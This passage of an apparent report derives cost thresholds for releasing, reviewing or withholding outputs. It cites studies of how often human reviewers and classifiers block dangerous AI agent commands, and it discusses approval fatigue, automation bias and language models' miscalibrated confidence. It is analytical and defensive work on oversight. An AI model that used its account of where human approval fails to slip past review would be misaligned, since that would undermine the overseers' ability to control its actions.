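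Donald Regan had published a similar case in 1980. Philosophers now usually discuss a version by Derek Parfit, who credited Regan, according to *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* (2008). Ten miners are underground, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither divides the water so that one miner drowns. If the shafts are equally likely, blocking either one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should therefore leave both shafts open, even though that is certain not to be the best action.

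Drug A and the open shafts give the same result in either state, so they are more like a review with a sure value than like the clerk. As with the clerk, though, accepting a small, known loss removes most of a large risk. Fred Feldman, who also discusses Jackson's case, argues that utilitarians who fear their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility to fix it. The difficulty is smaller for an accounts department than for a person weighing every consequence of an act, because the department needs only six numbers.

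If a designer trains a controller by labeling each past transfer with the action that turned out best, every right transfer gets the label "release" and every wrong one "abstain". A controller that learns to copy these labels will never ask for a review. An auditor who judges each decision by its result will likewise fault every review, either because the fee was unnecessary or because the company could have withheld the transfer for free.

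### Testing thresholds in medicine

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derives both ends of the window for doctors. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, test between that and a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and treat without testing above the higher one. Treatment corresponds to release, G is its benefit to the sick, and L is its harm to the healthy. The test's detection rate d is the share of healthy people it clears, and f is the share of sick people it misses. With these substitutions, the medical thresholds are the same as the clerk's formulas.

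Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, apply the thresholds to stable coronary artery disease, in which the arteries that supply the heart narrow. They value the benefit of treating a patient who has it at $105,000 and the loss from treating one who doesn't at $55,000. Without a test, treatment is worthwhile above 55/160, or 34%. A CT scan of the arteries costs $394, finds 93.7% of the patients who have the disease and clears 84.7% of those who don't, so d = 0.847 and f = 0.063. The thresholds are then

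- testing: (0.153 × 55,000 + 394)/(0.937 × 105,000 + 0.153 × 55,000) = 8.2%
- test-treatment: (0.847 × 55,000 − 394)/(0.847 × 55,000 + 0.063 × 105,000) = 86.8%

The scan is worth doing for most patients a doctor would have any doubt about. The ceiling formula gives a maximum worthwhile price of about $28,300 for a patient with a 34% chance of disease. The scan's actual price is under 2% of that, whereas the clerk's fee is nearly a quarter of the ceiling for invoices. A treadmill exercise test costs only $100 but detects 68% of sick patients and clears 77% of healthy ones. Despite its lower price, it is worth doing over a narrower range than the scan, from a 15% to a 56% chance of disease.

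European guidelines from 2013 recommended non-invasive tests for patients whose probability of disease was between 15% and 85%. According to Böttcher and Felder, the task force reasoned that the tests were wrong about 15% of the time, so outside this range doctors would make fewer mistakes by not testing. That argument gives both kinds of mistake equal weight and ignores the cost of the test. If treating a sick patient gains 1.9 times as much as treating a healthy one loses, the same 85%-accurate test is useful from about 8% to 75%, even before counting its cost. Because Böttcher and Felder chose the ratio of 1.9 to make the treadmill test's lower threshold 15%, their agreement with the guideline there does not independently support it.

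The decision to order a test should take into account what its result will lead to. In emergency medicine, *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation, made with Pauker and Kassirer's method, that doctors should not order a certain blood test when the chance of a clot in the lungs is below 1.8%. The blood test is simple, but a positive result obliges the doctor to order a CT scan, which does more harm than good at such low probabilities. Similarly, if every transfer the clerk blocks leads to an hour of telephone calls, the company should include that hour in the cost of review.

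### Yao's three-way decisions

The same window appears in Yiyu Yao's computer science work on *three-way decisions*, in which a program accepts, rejects or defers. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the middle region as one for "abstaining or a deferred decision", so abstaining there can mean putting off the decision. Withholding an output, which this report calls abstaining, corresponds to rejecting it.

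*Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (Lang and Cai, 2015) introduces the problem with an omelette. A cook has cracked five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be bad. Cracking it into the same bowl risks all five, while cracking it into a second bowl means washing that bowl. If the cook can also throw the egg away, then G is one egg, L is five, and the second bowl is a perfect review. Using it can be worthwhile only if washing it is less bad than losing 5/6 of an egg.

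Yao's method starts from six losses, one for each action when the object is good and when it is bad. Only four differences between them matter. When the object is bad, deferring saves w compared with accepting and wastes z compared with rejecting. When the object is good, deferring saves y compared with rejecting and wastes x compared with accepting. The program should accept when the probability that the object is good is at least α = w/(w + x), reject when it is at most β = z/(z + y), and defer in between. The middle region is open only if α is greater than β, which is the same as

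wy > xz.

For there to be a region where deferring is the best choice, the product of its savings in the two states, wy, must exceed the product of its losses, xz. For the clerk, the savings are w = dL − c and y = (1 − f)G − c, and the losses are x = fG + c and z = (1 − d)L + c. In the example, wy is 67.35 and xz is 2.55, so the region exists. Multiplying out wy > xz gives the same ceiling on c as before.

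Deferring may never be the best choice, even when its loss is between those of accepting and rejecting in each state. In one of Lang and Cai's examples, the average losses grow with time t, the threshold for accepting is α = (t + 11)/(4t + 14), and the threshold for rejecting is β = (2t + 6)/(3t + 12). At t = 0 these are 0.79 and 0.50, and objects with probabilities between them are deferred. The thresholds cross at about t = 2.5, although the losses stay in order. By t = 5, α is 0.47 and β is 0.59, so an object with a probability of 0.5 meets the conditions for both accepting and rejecting. Deferring is then never best, and the program should use the single threshold at which accepting and rejecting have equal expected loss, which is 0.52.

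All this assumes the losses are known, and Liu, Yao and Li call estimating them a main difficulty in applying the method. In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a robot's operator chooses them. A language model reads an instruction, and a program decides whether the robot should carry it out, ask the person a question, or refuse. The loss is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5, and otherwise ask. In tests on household instructions, the program's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. Some of that advantage may come from the 432 labelled examples Derner used to fit the program, which the simpler methods did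 not have.

Derner notes that raising the penalty for an unsafe action makes the robot ask more often but never refuse more often. This is because the penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction stays fixed at 2. Derner interprets that figure as 1 for the question plus a 1-in-20 chance that the robot later carries out the instruction anyway, with a penalty of 20. If the penalty for an unsafe action were 100 and the chance stayed at 1 in 20, the penalty for asking should be 6, and the robot should refuse whenever the instruction was less than 2/3 likely to be clear. The expected loss from a fallible review grows with the possible loss from an unsafe action. Derner also tried a version that estimates the penalty for the second decision from data, which is safer when the stakes may change.

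### When withholding is costly

So far, withholding an output has cost nothing except the gain forgone. Suppose now that the bank charges $50 to cancel a scheduled transfer, whether the controller cancels it or the clerk does. Withholding then loses a = 5 units in both states. Compared with withholding, delivering a right payment now gains G + a, or 6, and delivering a wrong one loses L − a, or 95. Every formula still holds with G + a in place of G and L − a in place of L:

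| | a = 0 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review ties with abstaining | 0.9315 | 0.6382 |
| Release ties with abstaining | 0.9901 | 0.9406 |
| Release ties with review | 0.9972 | 0.9942 |
| Highest fee at which review can win | 0.84 | 4.80 |

The window is now about five times as wide, and almost all of the change is at the lower end. At p = 0.95, the expected utility is −5 for abstaining, −4.05 for release and −0.26 for review, so the clerk's check has become much more valuable even though the clerk is no better at it.

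As L grows, the ceiling on the fee now approaches (G + a)(d − f), or 5.1 units. Even an enormous possible loss from release still doesn't justify unlimited spending on review, but it can justify a much higher fee when withholding also causes a large loss. With L = 100, the ceiling peaks at about 21 units when a = 49.5. It then falls to zero as a rises to L, where withholding an output is as bad as releasing a wrong one and the company should release everything.

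In medicine, the harm of withholding treatment usually falls only on patients who have the disease, so it adds to G and doesn't change L. De Rooij and colleagues report a study that asked clinicians to decide about imaginary HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. Their choices implied treating a stable hospital patient when the probability of tuberculosis was above 79.6%, and an unstable one when it was above 3.4%. The range of probabilities that justified an Xpert test was 8.2% to 97% for the stable patient and 0.08% to 23% for the unstable one. Tuberculous meningitis kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) gives treatment thresholds for it of 51.4% for a very stable patient and 0% for a very unstable one.

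These thresholds describe what clinicians choose, which may differ from the thresholds that maximize expected utility. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for tuberculosis of the lungs were around 2% to 3%, while clinicians asked for their own threshold said 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors count a death they cause as worse than a death they fail to prevent. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show that such a preference makes the best policy hard to find, because the policy then depends on how many patients would die if treated but survive if not. Nobody can determine that number from data, since the same patient can't be observed both treated and untreated. A company that minds paying a fraudster more than losing the same sum through delay doesn't have this problem. It knows it would have kept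 the money if it had withheld the payment, so it can express the preference by raising L.

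## How good are human reviewers, and how hard should they look?

In the running example, the clerk catches nine wrong transfers in ten. Reviewers usually catch a smaller share in experiments that plant errors for them to find. In one recent result, the share was so low that the company should never pay for the check if its clerk did no better.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these commands. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether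 the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier, a language model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

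The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command did not threaten their own projects. People may look harder when their own files are at risk. Anthropic published the result while making the classifier the default in place of manual approval, so it was also justifying a product change. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

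The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only six (5%) of those. Having people check everything the classifier approved would have raised total detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A designer who adds a human after an automatic check should therefore measure the human's detection rate on what the automatic check misses.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans submitted for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Both rates are weak evidence of how well people detect unsafe actions, because most commands are safe and deserve approval, while users may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, so reviewing plans may work better.

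### What such a reviewer is worth

As the previous section showed, review is worth at most GL(d − f)/(G + L). Anthropic did not report how often the testers blocked safe commands, so this calculation assumes f = 0, the case most favorable to them. With d = 0.136, the maximum is 100 × 0.136/101, or about 0.135 units. The clerk charges 0.2 units ($2), so the review window is empty, and at every p the company does better to release or withhold the transfer without review. The early-session rate of 17% raises the maximum only to 0.168 units. Even with no false alarms, the clerk would have to catch more than 20.2% of wrong transfers to be worth using.

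Permission prompts can still be useful, because a glance at a command costs much less than a clerk's check of an invoice. If a glance cost five cents, or 0.005 units, and caught 13.6% of errors, it would be better than either releasing without review or abstaining for p between 0.9886 and 0.9996. If the company could not withhold a transfer, even the $2 check would be better than releasing without review whenever p was below 0.985.

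With the classifier's d = 0.89, the same fee and f = 0, the ceiling is 0.88 and the window runs from 0.933 to 0.998. Anthropic gave no false-block rate (f) for this test either, and a high rate would narrow the window at both ends. At f = 0.2 the window would run from 0.949 to 0.996, and it would close once the classifier blocked about 69% of right transfers.

The true rate is probably far below that. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave figures for an earlier version with two stages. The first blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second reconsidered whatever the first had flagged, and together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage would therefore save 81 discounts per 1,000 right transfers but release another 104 of every 1,000 wrong ones. At the invoice's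 stakes, the first stage alone would do better unless the odds that a transfer was right were above about 128 to 1. With so few dangerous actions, the exact crossover is uncertain.

### Reviewers in other settings

People who expect errors find more of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so d was about 0.60 and f about 0.06. Some of the misses are debatable, since 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, d would be 0.68.

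*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) found a similar miss rate in a browser game where players made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Thirty-five percent of players caught every threat, but only 21% of players did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent approved every command.

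Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine prompts, whereas more than a third of the actions in Yan's study and about a third of the commands in Wauters's game should have been blocked. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity caused the lower detection rate among Anthropic's testers. If it did, assuming a fixed d overstates the value of review when p is high. Near the upper end of the clerk's window, only one transfer in 360 is wrong, so a company that tests its clerks on batches with many frauds may overestimate how many they would catch there.

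Expertise doesn't guarantee a high detection rate either. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only a slight effect. These are rates per error, and a reviewer can block a bad paper after finding just one. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the study's randomization was biased, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

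Automatic reviewers of research also miss many planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. Pooling all the systems' comments caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. Pooling also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

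In courts, actual review can fall far short of careful review. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 92 such requests in Los Angeles. The court had granted all 92, though six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. Its staff spend about four minutes on each case, and the average case is 55 pages long.

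The researchers then gave similar cases to 66 law students, with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. In half of the reviews, the student also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the files. For the most serious defects, unaided students rejected 73% of invalid cases and accepted 82% of valid ones. Students with the assistant rejected 82% and accepted 91%. Only 11 reviews in each group involved such a defect, so the assisted group caught one more invalid case. The drop in wrongly rejected valid cases, from 18% to 9%, is better supported because it is based on nearly 200 reviews. The assistant also cut the average time spent on a requirement by 26%.

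The table applies the invoice's stakes, G = 1 and L = 100, to the reviewers with both rates available or assumed. It shows how much the differences between them matter, although their rates would probably not be the same for invoices.

| Reviewer | d | f | Highest fee at which review can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in the running example | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | 0 (assumed) | 0.13 |
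| Anthropic's classifier | 0.89 | 0 (assumed) | 0.88 |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Law students alone (Worledge and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Law students with the assistant | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Los Angeles court | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Worledge and colleagues looked for it by comparing how assisted and unaided students judged the requirements that the assistant had got wrong. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The assistant still improved accuracy overall, because the benefit from its correct recommendations was larger. For a controller, this means that d can fall when the reviewer sees the system's argument for its output, even if the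 reviewer becomes more accurate on average.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows a long run of requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both call it a core weakness of human approval, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it. Approval fatigue can also lead people to turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage by AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31 of them, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it gave a script's name but not what the script would do to the user's files.

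*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the result comes from the curve's shape. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the curve also overstates reliability, since even early in a session they caught a smaller share of dangerous commands than Turan's reviewer does at the 20% floor.

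Fewer prompts may not restore attention. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who were asked to approve every action, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control.

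Detection rates can also fall for a more reasonable reason than fatigue. A reviewer who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and may decide to spend less time on it. Whether that decision is right depends on how much time a closer look would take and what it would find.

### How long to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking time as a choice. A worker receives an AI draft that contains a fault with probability q, which is 1 − p in the notation used here. If there is a fault, the time needed to find it varies, with an average of κ minutes. Using a formula from naval search theory of the 1940s, Lijo gives the chance of finding the fault within V minutes as

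1 − e^(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of faults in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, with fewer new faults each extra minute.

A fault that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c′ minutes later on, often to somebody else, so finding it saves c′ − R. The total expected cost of checking for V minutes, including what happens afterwards, is

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c′].

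At the start, each minute of checking finds a fault at a rate of q/κ, and so saves q(c′ − R)/κ minutes. Checking pays only if this is more than the minute it takes, which means that q must be above

κ/(c′ − R).

In Lijo's example, checking a draft takes 5 minutes (κ), a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped fault wastes 600 minutes. The threshold is therefore 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If a smaller share of drafts contain a fault, the worker should use them unchecked, though establishing such a low rate takes hundreds of fault-free trials.

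Above the threshold, the same calculation determines when to stop checking. After V minutes, the probability that the draft contains a fault the worker has not found is qe^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as this probability is above 0.85%, so the best checking time is κ ln(q/0.0085) minutes.

| Drafts with a fault (q) | Best checking time | Faults found | Drafts delivered with a fault |
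|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

The last column explains why a better model makes work faster but doesn't reduce the number of faults that escape. When faults become rarer, the worker reaches the stopping point sooner, so just as many escape as before. A better model improves quality only once it is so good that the worker stops checking altogether. Making faults easier to find does improve quality, because halving κ also halves the threshold. The number of escaped faults stays exactly the same only under this search formula and when the worker checks for a planned time. If the worker stops at the first fault instead, the share that escapes is 0.84% when q is 2% and 0.60% when q is 30%.

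A low detection rate is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. At q = 1%, the best worker in the example finds only 15% of faults, close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers found. The testers' rate would be reasonable if dangerous commands were rare and easy to undo, but much too low if a single command could destroy a company's database.

The clerk's effort can also be a choice. Suppose the clerk raises no false alarms and finds frauds according to Lijo's formula, so that $2 of checking catches 90%, $4 catches 99% and $6 catches 99.9%. For a transfer at p = 0.95, the best amount to spend is $3.52, which catches 98.3% and raises the expected utility of review from 0.25 to 0.51. If the clerk always spends $2, review is the best action for p between 0.927 and 0.998. If the clerk adjusts the time spent on each transfer, review is best for p between 0.62 and 0.999, mainly because doubtful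 transfers are checked for longer.

That gain depends on the clerk being able to detect every fraud by looking for long enough. If one fraud in twenty came with flawless records, d could never exceed 0.95, and review would be no better than abstaining below p = 5/6, however long the clerk checked. Litvak's omissions, which every system missed, suggest such a limit is realistic.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

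A worker who overestimates a model's reliability will check too little. In Lijo's example, someone who believes that faults are ten times rarer than they are, but still does some checking, saves about 12 minutes per draft and lets through ten times as many faults. Including the later harm from those faults, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Believing that faults are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes, so a worker who is unsure should err towards trusting the model less.

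Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another model drafted short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies, and Lijo changed one figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was better than checking none if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

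When the stated error rate was true, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At 2%, three-quarters of reviews checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and from 10% upwards all of them did. No errors escaped at those higher rates because nine lookups cover every figure, whereas Lijo's formula predicts a small, constant rate of escaped errors. Lijo also found that one lookup caught 32% of errors and three caught 48%, so partial checking had some value, but the reviewer rarely did it.

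To test the effect of a false error rate, Lijo used 40 drafts, 30% of which had an error. The reviewer caught all 12 errors when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine errors reached the final brief. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

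The reviewer corrected every error exposed by a line it looked up, so its detection rate fell because it looked up fewer lines, not because it judged badly. Lijo tested one model, with planted errors and with the costs written into its instructions, and human reviewers may respond differently. With a reviewer like this one, d depends on what the controller reports to it about p. If the controller overstates p, it will send too few outputs to review, and the reviewer will miss more of the errors in those it does send.

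## Can the probability be trusted, and do language models act on it?

The calculations so far have taken p as given. In practice, p often comes from a language model, and the same model may also make the decision. A good decision needs a probability that matches how often outputs are right, a threshold derived from the costs, and an action consistent with that threshold. A controller that fails only one of these requirements can still lose money, and the remedy depends on which one.

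### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose the controller gives each of 1,000 transfers a probability of 0.998. It releases them all, because 0.998 is above 0.9972, the probability at which release and review are equally good. If the figure is accurate, two of the transfers are fraudulent and the company gains 998 − 200 = 798 units. If the true figure is 0.98, 20 are fraudulent and the company loses 1,020 units, or $10,200. Sending the same transfers to the clerk would have gained 531 units. The controller applied the right threshold correctly, but an error of 1.8 percentage points in p left the company 1,551 units worse off than review would have.

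Understating p again costs much less than overstating it. If the controller states 0.98 when the truth is 0.998, it sends all 1,000 transfers to the clerk and gains 728 units instead of 798. This small error in p overstates the rate of fraud tenfold, as 2% instead of 0.2%.

The estimates need *discrimination* as well as calibration, which means that right outputs tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. If 98% of transfers are genuine, a controller that gives every transfer a probability of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which ones are safe to release. If the controller could split the 1,000 transfers into 500 at 0.999 and 500 at 0.961, the company could release the safer half and review the rest. That would gain 611 units, 80 more than reviewing them all.

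### The thresholds models use when nobody sets one

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated a model's threshold from its confidence by stating an accuracy figure in the prompt. They gave eight models cases such as loan applications, hotel bookings, online comments and film preferences. Each prompt included a simple statistical rule and how often it was right, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human. The researchers used the change in each model's escalation rate with the stated accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

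The last column below turns each of these implied thresholds into the costs that would justify it, using their formula for the tie.

| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of a wrong decision, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none is high enough |
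| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that the line fitted to the model's choices puts the escalation rate above 50% even when the prediction is certain to be right. A straight line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. These prompts stated no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious controller with the same prompt. Model size doesn't predict how readily a model escalates, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model less readily.

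To estimate the models' confidence in their own predictions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model then escalated as often as it had when the prompt gave an accuracy of 90%, they counted it as 90% confident. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. The method assumes that removing the figure changes a model's confidence but not its threshold, which may not be true.

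A model's average confidence can be close to its average accuracy even when its confidence is far off on some types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy 78%, but it was underconfident by 38 percentage points on one type of loan case and overconfident by 27 on one type of online comment. Confidence was also largely unrelated to how often a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimated confidence, 97%, but still escalated most of the time.

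DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%. They counted how often each model chose the action with the lower expected cost, with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Costs not stated | Costs stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
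| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither extended reasoning nor being given the costs helped much by itself. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but without the costs it also escalated less, so it acted too often. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

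Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. After this training the model made only one error, even though the tests included film preferences, which were not in the training data. The error was on a case where acting and escalating had the same expected cost, so it did not increase the expected cost.

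The trained model still depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught the model to find the correct threshold and act on it, but not to estimate p reliably.

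### Whether stated stakes change decisions

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models work out a threshold for themselves. The prompts gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a mistake, but never stated the threshold these scores imply. With a penalty of 100, the stakes match those of the invoice, and a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

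On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, all ten models answered nearly everything at every penalty, although more than half of their answers were wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is correct, because a penalty is no evidence about whether an answer is right. But their confidence was much too high, averaging between 51% and 94% depending on the model, and was typically 47 to 85 points away from the model's accuracy.

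Moon made the task easier by stating the threshold directly, in Kalai and colleagues' wording. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. With this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased abstention or left it the same.

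Abstention was already 93% at the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. Without the added line, it had room to rise but fell by 5.5 points. Other wording changes at 0.75 gave rates from 9% to 55%, the highest from a prompt that let the model say it didn't know and gave no threshold. A designer who saw abstention jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the model had begun to take errors seriously, when it had only responded to being offered a particular reply.

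Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9 if its confidence stays the same. Without the added line, the models' decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version. In another test, the prompt also gave the probability, for example that a proposed answer was 70% likely to be correct. The model should give that answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

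Larger models have done better in a different kind of test. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer choices in the first round. GPT-4o's first-round confidence predicted its abstentions in the second round much better than question difficulty did.

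They also changed the model's confidence directly. In Gemma 3 27B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came through changes in the confidence assigned to the options, so confidence helped cause the abstentions.

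Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate their probability of being right, compare it with a stated threshold, and ask for expert help if the estimate was lower. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o didn't apply it accurately. According to a curve fitted to its choices, at 80% confidence it would abstain half the time when the threshold was only 46%. The switch from answering to abstaining was also gradual. By the same curve, at a threshold of 99%, close to the one for the invoice, GPT-4o would withhold 63% of outputs it is certain about and release 25% of those it is 90% sure of. Releasing a transfer at p = 0.9 loses 9.1 units on average, so a gradual switch can cause large losses when L is large.

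These results conflict less than they seem to, because confidence can determine which questions a model declines even if the stated costs don't affect how many it declines. The prompts also differed, in that Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the comparison step by step, whereas Wang and colleagues gave only the penalties and left the model to derive the threshold. Both studies included a large model from the DeepSeek V3 series, which responded to a stated threshold in the first study but hardly at all to penalties in the second. This suggests that model size doesn't fully explain the difference.

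Model size probably matters too. Moon tested smaller models than Kumaran and colleagues did, and in three model families the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. Moon also notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

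Kumaran and colleagues also chose conditions in which abstention was common enough to study. They left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma rarely abstained with the original instructions, so they wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their evidence that confidence can drive abstention is strong, but a company can't assume its own model and prompt will behave the same way. All these studies used models older than the strongest available at the end of 2026.

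### When the costs change the probability

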